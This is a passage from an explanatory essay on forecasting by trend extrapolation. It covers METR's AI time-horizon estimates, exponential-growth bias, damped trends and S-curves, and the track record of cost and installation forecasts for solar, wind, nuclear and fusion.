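1.3 × √(1.67 + 1.67²/6) ≈ 1.9 doublings

An 80% interval around 7 hours then runs from a little over 1 hour to about 40. This calculation is rough because it applies a pattern found in the costs of chemicals and computer hardware to a measure of AI ability that grew faster than any of those costs fell. But an interval that wide would have been a better summary of what anyone could infer from the trend alone in March 2025. METR's own informal range was similarly wide. METR was fairly confident only that the horizon was doubling between one and four times a year, which implies a range of 3 to 100 hours.

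### Which years to fit

In early 2025, forecasters had to decide whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. METR calculated that fitting the trend only to data from 2024 and 2025 would move the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks about 2.5 years earlier.

There was a good statistical reason to use the longer record. The faster trend was about 14 months old, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in it because it contained only seven leading models. With time measured in months, the error formula gives a forecast 20 months ahead a variance of (20 + 20²/14)σ², or about 49σ², using 14 months of data, and about 26σ² using the full six years. The error bars on the short-record forecast should therefore be nearly 40% wider. But this assumes that the underlying growth rate never changed. If it did change in 2024, including the earlier years narrows the error bars around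 a wrong estimate of the current rate.

Many people forecast a value between the long-run trend and the faster one. In the 2025 forecasts that he reviews in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd often chose the halfway point, because it was unclear whether growth would revert to its old pace. For the time horizon, halfway between doubling every seven months and doubling every four months is about 15 hours by November 2026. That was a reasonable hedge on the evidence available, but it was too low.

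More data did not settle the matter quickly. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated doubling times of about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the whole record. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much faster. By January 2026, METR had estimates for three starting dates and two sets of tasks:

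| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row is the same in both columns partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023. In the other rows, the new tasks lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. The rates in the table give forecasts from 9 to 115 hours when applied to the same twenty months, starting from one hour. The forecast from the shortest window with the newest tasks would have been about four times too high, while the seven-month trend's forecast was too low by roughly the same factor. The 2025 results therefore don't show that forecasters should simply fit the most recent data.

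Statistical tests can help show whether a line with a bend fits the data well enough to justify the extra assumption. The research group Epoch AI ran such a test on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Using data through December 2025, it found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. A similar test on METR's horizons found that growth was 40% faster from October 2024.

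Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data on each of four measures and checking how well they predicted the rest. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures, including the time horizon. Those three mostly concern mathematics and programming. On the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code, a single straight line predicted best. Even where progress had sped up, several curves did almost equally well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. Nobody could have run these tests in March 2025, because most of the data did not exist yet.

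Cotra faced the same decision in January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up and raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The 12-hour result for Claude Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours, which was based on different tasks, was close to the January median.

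### Reasons for a trend to continue

A fitted line doesn't show why the quantity is growing, so many trend modellers also look at the causes. For AI these are mainly investment, the amount of computing each dollar buys, and better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing. Their effects multiply. Suppose that each year spending on training doubles, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, and algorithms need half as much computing for the same result. Effective computing power then grows 5.6 times a year (2 × 1.4 × 2) and doubles every 4.8 months. If spending stops growing and nothing else changes, the yearly factor falls to 2.8 and the doubling time rises to 8.1 months.

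This kind of breakdown lets a forecaster check each part separately. For example, companies announce data centers years before they open, and those announcements are firmer evidence about next year's computing power than a trend line. The forecaster still has to assume how much each doubling of computing power will improve AI systems, and usually takes that from another fitted trend. Forecasts of investment are often extrapolations too.

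Todd's March 2025 forecast was an argument of this type. It named four drivers of progress: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), more computing while a model works on a problem, and better software for turning models into agents. Todd argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But these reasons to expect continued progress did not show how fast it would be, and several of the article's numbers were too low.

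Knowing what caused a change in the trend can also help a forecaster choose which years to use. The bend in 2024 roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models improved by 14 index points a year and other models by 6, which is a reason to treat the years since 2024 as a new period. But the growth of reinforcement learning could also be a reason to expect the faster progress to end. A company can expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow no faster than the budget does. Both explanations fitted the facts in early 2025, so a forecaster could have picked the one that supported the growth rate they already preferred.

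### Letting growth speed up

Some models go further and let the growth rate itself increase. A simple version makes each doubling shorter than the last. If the first takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it, the total time for all of them is

*d* + *dr* + *dr*² + … = *d*/(1 − *r*)

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Over short periods, assuming that doublings speed up makes little difference. Starting from a task length of one hour, a constant four-month doubling time gives 8 hours after a year, and the accelerating version gives about 10. After three years, the constant rate gives 512 hours and the accelerating one gives nearly 4 million, or about 1,900 years of full-time work. That is an absurd length for a task, but a forecaster can't rule out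 the accelerating curve from the first year of data.

METR considered a curve of this type in March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better. By April 2026, accelerating curves were among those that did well in Epoch's tests. One argument for them is that an AI able to complete every task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system ever arrives, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially before then.

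The main argument is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR studied this at Anthropic with access to internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the central estimate that ability is advancing about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations.

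Even if the estimate is right, doubling the growth rate once only makes the straight line steeper. The line curves upward if the faster progress produces better AI researchers, who speed up progress again, and so on. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out that if the speedup compounds in this way, superintelligence arrives within a year. That result depends almost entirely on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and forecasters have only about a year of relevant data to estimate this.

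## Why people flatten rising curves, and when that is right

People who continue a rising curve by eye usually draw it too flat. Psychologists call this error exponential-growth bias when the curve is exponential, and trend damping more generally. Statisticians also flatten trends, but on purpose, because doing so makes most business and economic forecasts more accurate. Flattening therefore improves forecasts for some series but worsens them for others, and early data often don't show which kind a forecaster has.

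### Extrapolating by eye

Suppose an index stood at 3 in 1971 and then rose to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 22,000 in 1980. Most people find this hard to believe. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives this example and summarizes the best-known experiments on the subject, which Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975.

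When the true series is e^(*bx*), people continue it as if each step multiplied the last value by

α × e^(β*b*)

Here β is the share of the exponent that people take into account, and α reflects a general willingness to name large numbers. Someone with perfect intuition would have a value of 1 for both. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw a table of numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If α is 1, someone with the table would predict about 400 for 1980, and someone with the graph would predict about 180.

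Participants made the same error whether they extrapolated one year at a time or all at once, and they used the same multiplier at every step. They understood that the series grows by a constant factor but badly underestimated that factor.

More data can make people flatten a rising curve even more. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same curve as three, five or seven numbers, with the same first and last values. Predictions from seven numbers were about a third as high as predictions from three. The researchers had expected this because they thought people judge growth from the differences between neighboring numbers, which shrink when more numbers are placed between the same two endpoints. People who follow a technology through frequent small updates may make the same error.

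Presenting growth as a decline can also help people extrapolate it more accurately. Rising crime, for example, can be reported as a falling average time between crimes. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students numbers that fell exponentially instead of rising. The median student took account of 54 to 65% of the exponent, and the best quarter were close to the right answer.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found that people underestimate exponential growth less when they are told the doubling time instead of the growth rate. For example, an outbreak of 974 cases that grows by 26% a day will reach about a million cases in 30 days. The median guess was 15,000 among people told the daily growth rate and 256,000 among people told that cases double every three days. Logarithmic charts help too. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception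 of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential curves, though less so on a logarithmic scale. METR reports doubling times and uses logarithmic charts, so its readers have both aids.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study, which is still widely cited, "seriously flawed". The general finding does not depend on that study, because other researchers have since found the bias with different methods and different people. According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, the bias occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. A trend modeller who calculates a forecast in a spreadsheet avoids the error in the calculation, but may still find the answer too large to believe.

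### Error or adaptation

People may flatten rising curves because their intuition fails, or because they have reasonably learned that most growth slows down. In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) ran three experiments to compare explanations. Participants saw a graph of a company's results over 50 periods and clicked to predict the next eight.

The traditional explanation is that people start from the last data point and don't adjust far enough for the trend. If so, they should flatten every trend at least a little. In the second experiment, 299 people, offered bonuses for accuracy, extended straight lines of different slopes. When the data were noisy, they extended a line that rose 6.2 pixels per period as if it rose only 4.9, but they extended a line that rose 0.6 pixels per period as if it rose 1.2, which too little adjustment can't explain.

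People might instead flatten curves because they drift toward the average of the trends they have just seen, and the experiments did find such drift. With noisy data, participants continued a line of slope 3.8 with a slope of 3.9 if their other lines were mostly steeper, and 3.2 if the others were flatter. In the third experiment, the researchers gave each person only one graph, so there were no other trends to average. People still flattened straight lines and accelerating curves. They also continued a slowing curve too steeply, but this result disappears when the analysis includes participants with extreme answers.

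Harvey and Reimers conclude that people compare each series with the trends they have seen in life. In nature and business, growth usually outruns its resources and slows, so a forecaster who expects this will usually be right. Flattening the curve counted as an error in the experiments only because the researchers' curves continued unchanged. An earlier study by the psychologist Gideon Keren fits this explanation. He asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices that had been rising exponentially. The Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, flattened the trend much less than the Canadians did.

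The experiments are stronger evidence against the simpler explanations than for this one. Harvey and Reimers did not measure which trends their participants were used to, so they could not test whether people flatten curves by the right amount. If experience does set the amount, people will flatten too much whenever something grows faster than anything they have known.

### Forecasts of COVID-19

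The COVID-19 pandemic tested these habits outside the laboratory. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public for four forecasts about the end of that year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The researchers recruited the experts through social media. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. The table gives the median forecasts. The "numerate public" are members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

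| | Outcome | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

All three groups greatly underestimated deaths and infections. The experts did better on every question, and their advantage was largest on infections, which spread exponentially. Both the experts and the public were also overconfident. Each person gave a 75% interval for each of four answers, so on average three intervals should have contained the truth. The average was 1.8 intervals for experts and 0.5 for the public.

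Exponential-growth bias is only part of the explanation. Britain was already in lockdown, so a good forecast had to allow for slower growth. British deaths had been doubling every three or four days in late March, and at that rate they would have exceeded the country's population before the end of June. The experts were right to expect growth to slow, but they overestimated how much it would. A second wave in the autumn accounts for much of their underestimate of deaths, but the first wave alone killed more than 30,000 people.

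Forecasters have made the opposite error in other epidemics, predicting too many deaths. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Only 37% of the predictions were between half and one and a half times the actual number of deaths, and four of the seven predictions meant as best cases were still too high.

Human judgment also compares fairly well with formal models over short periods. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) reviews three studies of flu and COVID-19 in which people tended to predict cases better than the models. In the two COVID-19 studies, the models' combined forecast was better for deaths. Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so models can use earlier case counts to predict them.

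### The damped trend

In the early 1980s, Everette Gardner was forecasting demand for spare parts in the US Navy and worried that trend forecasts were filling warehouses with parts that nobody needed. Gardner and the statistician Eddie McKenzie developed a compromise between extending a trend and ignoring it. A plain trend forecast adds the same growth *b* at every step, for a total of *hb* after *h* steps. The damped trend multiplies the growth by a factor φ, between 0 and 1, at each step. The total is then

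(φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*) × *b* = φ(1 − φ^*h*)/(1 − φ) × *b*

Setting φ to 1 gives ordinary trend extrapolation, and setting it to 0 gives a status-quo forecast. With values in between, the forecast rises more slowly at each step, and its total rise approaches a limit of φ/(1 − φ) steps' worth of growth, or 9 steps' worth when φ is 0.9.

We can also think of φ as the chance that a trend survives each period. If growth stops for good when the trend fails, the series will still be growing in period *i* with probability φ^*i*, and its expected total growth is the sum above. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) gives a similar interpretation, in which φ/(1 − φ) is the average number of periods before a trend changes.

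Damping has a strong record. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested it on 1,001 series from the first of statistician Spyros Makridakis's forecasting competitions, in which entrants forecast the hidden last part of each series. Damping was more accurate than a straight trend, especially far ahead. Harvey and Reimers report the same result for the 3,003 series of the third competition, in 2000.

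Gardner, who invented the damped trend and argues for it in a review of the evidence, reports that only one method has beaten it in a published comparison. That method, Theta, won in the third competition. It turned out to be equivalent to smoothing the data and adding half the slope of a fitted straight line, so it also flattens trends.

But these are averages over mostly business and economic data, and the series differed greatly. When Gardner and McKenzie let a program choose φ for each series in the third competition, it damped the trend in 84% of them, and in about half of those hardly any trend remained. It left a strong trend undamped in about 12% of all the series. Gardner acknowledges that the method may forecast too low when a series has a strong trend.

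The time horizon from the previous section shows how large this error can be. METR measured it at about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. To damp an exponential trend, the forecaster applies the formula to the logarithm of the quantity, so that the growth rate shrinks.

| Damping | Months' worth of growth after 20 months | Forecast, 7-month doubling | Forecast, 4-month doubling |
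|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 7 hours | 32 hours |
| φ = 0.9 per year | 18.3 | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| φ = 0.9 per month | 7.9 | 2.2 hours | 3.9 hours |

Damping by 10% a month gives a forecast of 2.2 or 3.9 hours and implies that the horizon would never exceed about five hours. Damping by 10% a year does little harm over this period. A forecaster who borrows a typical φ from monthly sales data without considering the time scale will therefore make a large error.

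Gardner's method would probably not have given 0.9 a month here. The program sets φ near 1 when a trend is strong and steady, and METR's trend had been fairly straight on a logarithmic scale for six years. A trend with a 90% chance of continuing each month would have had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of lasting that long. The low forecasts in the bottom row come from flattening the curve out of habit, without checking how persistent this trend had been.

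Armstrong, Green and Graefe's checklist for cautious forecasting recommends damping a recent trend toward the long-term one if the two point in different directions. Gardner also objects to this rule, arguing that every lasting change starts out looking like a short-term departure, so the rule will miss real turning points. Forecasters who moved toward METR's older, slower trend in early 2025 made forecasts that were too low for a similar reason.

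### S-curves and hidden ceilings

Growth that depends on a limited resource often follows an S-curve. It looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. Harvey and Reimers list examples that include animal populations, tumors, new technologies and donations after natural disasters. The standard equation, for a quantity that starts at 1, grows at an initial rate of about *k* and has a ceiling of *L*, is

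*y* = *L* / (1 + (*L* − 1)e^(−*kt*))

When *y* is far below *L*, this is nearly the same as e^(*kt*). The growth rate is proportional to the gap between *y* and the ceiling *L*, so it falls as *y* rises and is half the original rate when *y* reaches half of *L*. The table compares S-curves with a pure exponential.

| Pure exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
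|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 | 909 |

In the first row, the quantity has grown about tenfold, but its value differs by less than 10% between curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of 100. Few measurements of AI ability are precise enough to detect a difference that small. For example, METR's 95% interval for a single model in early 2026 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

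The forecaster also has to estimate *k* from the same data. An exponential that grows 4% more slowly than the one in the table would reach 9.2 in the first row, the same value as the S-curve with a ceiling of 100. By the last row, the slower exponential would reach about 770, while the S-curve would reach 91.

Castro and colleagues showed this problem in 2020 using the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. They found that a slowdown in new infections was not enough to predict when the peak would come, or whether the lockdown would bring the epidemic under control. This was true even with error-free artificial data. Their model could predict a short way ahead, but beyond that the possible paths spread out extremely fast.

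Fitting an S-curve to early data is therefore no safer than fitting an exponential. The curve will level off somewhere, but the fitted ceiling depends mostly on noise. Better information about a ceiling usually comes from outside the series. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and Tesla can't grow larger than the world economy. For AI, the comparable limits are the supply of chips, electricity and money, and forecasters can estimate some of these a few years ahead.

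A ceiling matters more the closer it is. An S-curve falls short of the exponential by roughly the share of the ceiling it has already reached. At 1% of the ceiling the shortfall is about 1%, and three more doublings would raise it only to about 7%. So if the ceiling is far away, even someone certain that growth will end can reasonably extend the exponential for another year, but would be unwise to extend it for ten.

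### Trends that broke

Many impressive trends have ended. Intel's processors ran at 5 megahertz in 1978 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace they would have reached about 625 gigahertz by 2024. The fastest desktop chips that year ran at about 6 gigahertz, because higher speeds produce more heat than a chip can get rid of.

Airliners cruised at about 330 kilometers per hour in the mid-1930s and about 900 in the late 1950s. They still cruise at about 900 today, though the same growth rate would have taken them to roughly 20,000. Faster flight was physically possible, and Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But supersonic flight was noisy and expensive, and few passengers would pay for it.

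National economies also tend to slow down after unusually fast growth. The economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers argued in 2014 that a country's growth in one decade is a poor guide to the next, and that forecasts for China and India relied too much on their recent success. If a country has been growing by 10% a year, the world average is 2%, and growth in successive decades has a correlation of 0.3, Kahneman and Tversky's correction from the first section gives a forecast of 2 + 0.3 × 8, or 4.4% a year, for the next decade.

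This argument applies only partly to AI. Regression toward the average is strongest when a forecaster picks the fastest growers from a large group, because some of them were lucky. People pay attention to AI partly because it has been growing fast. But luck can explain one country's good decade more easily than steady improvement by several competing companies.

Trend modellers reply that a long trend may consist of several S-curves, with a new method taking over as an old one levels off. The usual example is computing, which kept getting cheaper as manufacturers moved from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. When clock speeds stalled, manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and total computing power per chip kept growing. Extrapolating the number of transistors worked far better than extrapolating clock speed, which gave an answer wrong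 by a factor of about 100.

Broad measures are more likely than narrow ones to keep growing, because more than one method can contribute to them. AI ability is a broad measure. When progress from larger training runs seemed to be slowing, reasoning models provided another source of improvement. But a new method may not arrive in time, as with aircraft speeds, and the examples people give of successive S-curves tend to be technologies where one did.

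Trends can also speed up. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $7 million in late 2007, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. At that rate it would still have been above $1 million four years later, but new kinds of sequencing machines brought it down to about $8,000. The time horizon also began to grow faster in 2024, as the previous section describes.

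Upward breaks matter because damping is justified only if trends slow down more often, or by more, than they speed up. They evidently did in the Makridakis competitions. That may not hold for a technology with growing investment and a steady supply of new methods, and a forecaster who allows only for slowdowns will tend to make forecasts that are too low. A plain exponential with wide error bars on both sides is often a better summary than a damped curve with narrow ones.

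### When only the test score levels off

Scores on AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) follow S-curves for a simpler reason: no system can score more than 100%. Suppose a system's odds of answering a typical question correctly multiply by nine every year.

| Year | Odds of a correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 81 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
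| 5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |

The odds improve by the same factor every year, but the score hardly moves at first, then jumps by 40 points a year, and finally seems to stall. In year 2, a forecaster who expects no change predicts 10% for year 3, and one who extends the last gain of about nine points predicts 19%. The actual score in year 3 is 50%. In year 4, extending the last gain gives an impossible 130% for year 5. Forecasters can avoid both errors by extending the trend in the odds, or in their logarithm, instead of the trend in the score.

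In the last row, the system makes about an eighth as many mistakes as a year earlier, even though its progress seems to have slowed. Many benchmarks also have a few wrong answers in their answer keys, so scores may level off a little below 100% even if the systems keep improving. A better sign of a limit on ability would be a score that stays at, say, 60% for several generations of models while skilled people can answer the remaining questions and developers are still trying to raise the score. Once a score is near its maximum, only harder tasks can show whether progress has slowed.

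## The record on solar power, batteries and other technologies

Solar panels, chemicals and power stations have much longer records than AI systems, so researchers can check status-quo forecasting and trend extrapolation against decades of results. They usually do this with a hindcast, which forecasts the later part of a record using only the earlier part and compares the forecast with what happened. In these tests, simple trends have done well for technologies whose costs were already falling. Specialists were usually too cautious about solar and wind power and too hopeful about nuclear power.

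### Hindcasts across many technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to compare six formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each technology had between 10 and 39 years of data on cost and production. Wright's law, in which costs fall with cumulative production, did slightly better than Moore's law, in which they fall with time. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that the researchers dropped it.

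The choice of technology affected the size of the errors about ten times as much as the choice of formula. Beer, sugar and aluminum, whose costs had hardly changed, were among the easiest to forecast. Solar power was harder. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They put the typical error at a factor of two in either direction for 2020 and a factor of about five for 2030.

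Farmer and Lafond, whose error formula appears in an earlier section, made 6,391 forecasts for their 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes in cost. They found no significant tendency for forecasts up to 11 years ahead to be too high or too low. Beyond 11 years, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

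Damping a trend usually helped in the forecasting competitions, but if plain trends are right on average for a decade, damping them will make the cost forecasts too high. Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts improved with longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. The best forecasts of METR's time horizon fitted only the latest years, but doing so would not have improved forecasts in this sample.

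Even a good trend leaves a lot of uncertainty. The price of a solar panel, per watt of capacity, fell from $256 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, which is a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a median of about $0.15 for 2030, in 2013 dollars, and a 95% range from $0.02 to about $1.20. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

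### Experts against trend models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared trend models with expert judgment. The expert forecasts came from structured surveys in which specialists estimated future costs and gave ranges. The trend forecasts came from four methods based on Moore's or Wright's law. The researchers started the forecasts from various past years and compared them with actual costs in 2019.

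The comparison covered the costs of solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, nuclear power and two kinds of electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. For five of the six technologies, the median trend forecast was closer to the actual cost than the experts' median, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service. The trend models' 90% ranges were also much more likely to contain the actual cost. But the median forecasts from both the experts and the trend models were too high for five of the six technologies.

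The experts could draw on knowledge that had not yet reached published data, but this apparent advantage did not make up for their caution or for ranges that were often too narrow. Still, the researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from one of the institutes involved, notes that the forecasts extended at most ten years ahead and that some of the experts' ranges contained the actual cost. The six technologies were also affected by many of the same climate policies, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests.

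In a 2015 survey, wind specialists gave low-cost estimates for onshore and offshore wind that they thought actual costs had a 10% chance of falling below. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) reports that costs were lower than even these estimates by 2019 or 2020. In a 2020 survey, 140 experts forecast future costs about half as high as those forecast in 2015.

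Extending the old trend would also have underestimated how fast the cost of onshore wind power fell. Over those five years, the cost fell by 35 to 46% with each doubling of experience, which Berkeley Lab estimates is two to four times the long-run rate.

### Why solar forecasts were too cautious

Integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy and the climate together to compare climate policies, produced much larger errors. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

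The table applies these rates to an installation that cost $100 in 2010. The trend row uses a decline of about 10% a year, the rate at which solar costs had fallen over several decades.

| | Yearly fall | Cost in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | $77 |
| Upper limit of the projections | 6% | $54 |
| Long-run trend | 10% | $35 |
| Actual | 15% | $20 |

The average projection was too high by a factor of almost four, while the extrapolated trend was too high by a factor of 1.8. Modellers do not present their projections as forecasts, but governments use them to estimate what climate policies will cost.

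Many of these models contain Wright's law, but the modellers in effect flatten the trend by adding limits on how fast countries can build solar power and a minimum below which its cost can't fall. They add limits because the models otherwise tend to switch to solar power implausibly fast. But actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the minimums, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence for having such minimums at all.

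Experts may also be cautious for a social reason. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar power has achieved it. That fall is equivalent to the 15% a year in the table.

Way and colleagues ran their own hindcasts using Wright's law, with error bars. For solar power, wind power and batteries, most of the later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. The method did less well on electrolyzers, which had a short and erratic record. The hindcasts had some benefit of hindsight because they used the actual growth in production, which a forecaster at the time would also have had to predict. But Way and colleagues also cite a published forecast of 2020 solar costs, made in 2010 using Wright's law, that was far more accurate than any of the projections from the assessment models or the International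 Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy.

Specialists have been slow to correct the error. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 data paper, notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

In energy, specialists often expected little change. Many of the people who extended trends came from outside the industry, including researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Expertise therefore does not in itself lead people to extrapolate, so something else must explain why some AI experts do.

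### Solar installations through 2026

The IEA has also underestimated how much solar capacity countries would install. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the pattern in a well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra. In each yearly outlook, the IEA assumed that annual installations would stay at about their latest level, so total capacity would grow by about the same amount every year. The next year, it raised the starting point and again projected flat annual installations.

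The 2018 outlook was even more cautious. Its main scenario had annual installations falling to about 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2025 the world installed 634 GW, about seven times as much. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review of outlooks going back to 1993, which found that even the most progressive scenarios were far too low.

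Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects new solar installations to fall by 14% in 2026, to 547 GW, the first fall in more than a decade. If installations had grown by 44%, the average yearly growth in solar output over three decades, they would have passed 900 GW. The research firm BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 GW in August but had cut this to 556 GW by the end of November.

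The main cause was a policy change in China, which accounted for more than 60% of new capacity in 2025. That year China began requiring solar and wind producers to sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices than before. Forecasters could not have predicted this from past installations. A specialist in Chinese energy policy had a better chance, but BloombergNEF's forecast shows that specialists could also miss the size of the effect until late in the year.

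The IEA's flat forecast now looks sensible. Its 2025 outlook projected average installations of 540 to 650 GW a year through 2035, depending on the scenario (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). Its latest forecast is 3.6 terawatts from 2026 to 2031, or about 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). One year can't make up for decades of underestimates, but anyone who had concluded from them that solar installations always exceed a flat forecast would have been wrong about 2026.

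It is too early to tell whether solar power is approaching the top of an S-curve. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds that standard methods of fitting S-curves tend to place the ceiling too low, sometimes even after 30% of the growth has happened. Using a different method based on 120 historical growth records, Wagenvoort forecasts a median of 80,000 terawatt-hours of solar energy a year by 2050, roughly as much useful energy as the world consumes today, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 470,000. The same method gives a median of only about 5,000 terawatt-hours for wind, which is below many official climate scenarios.

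The slowdown will also help to show whether Moore's law or Wright's law predicts better, because each doubling of total installed capacity will take longer than the last if installations stay near 600 GW a year.

### Nuclear power and fusion

Experts made the opposite error about nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Over the period they cover, the cost of electricity from new US plants generally rose by a factor of two or three.

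Trend extrapolation is often said to have failed for nuclear power, and it would have failed for output but not for costs. Anyone who extended the measured costs would have expected them to keep rising. The error was to assume that nuclear power would get cheaper with experience, as many other technologies had. Way and colleagues note that nuclear output grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar output has in recent decades, and then leveled off. But a forecaster at the time could have seen that nuclear power was not getting cheaper as it spread, which is an important difference from solar power.

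Fusion forecasts have been too optimistic for even longer. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion plant sells electricity. Fusion had no prices or sales to extrapolate, so forecasts like this relied on judgment.

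Fusion did have a measure of technical progress, which combines the temperature and density of the fuel with how long it holds its heat. This measure rose by a factor of thousands between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, then nearly stalled for two decades. One reason is that the next big step depended on ITER, a giant reactor in France that is still under construction. Even a steep, well-measured trend can stall when each further step requires a project of that size.

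### Which technologies improve steadily

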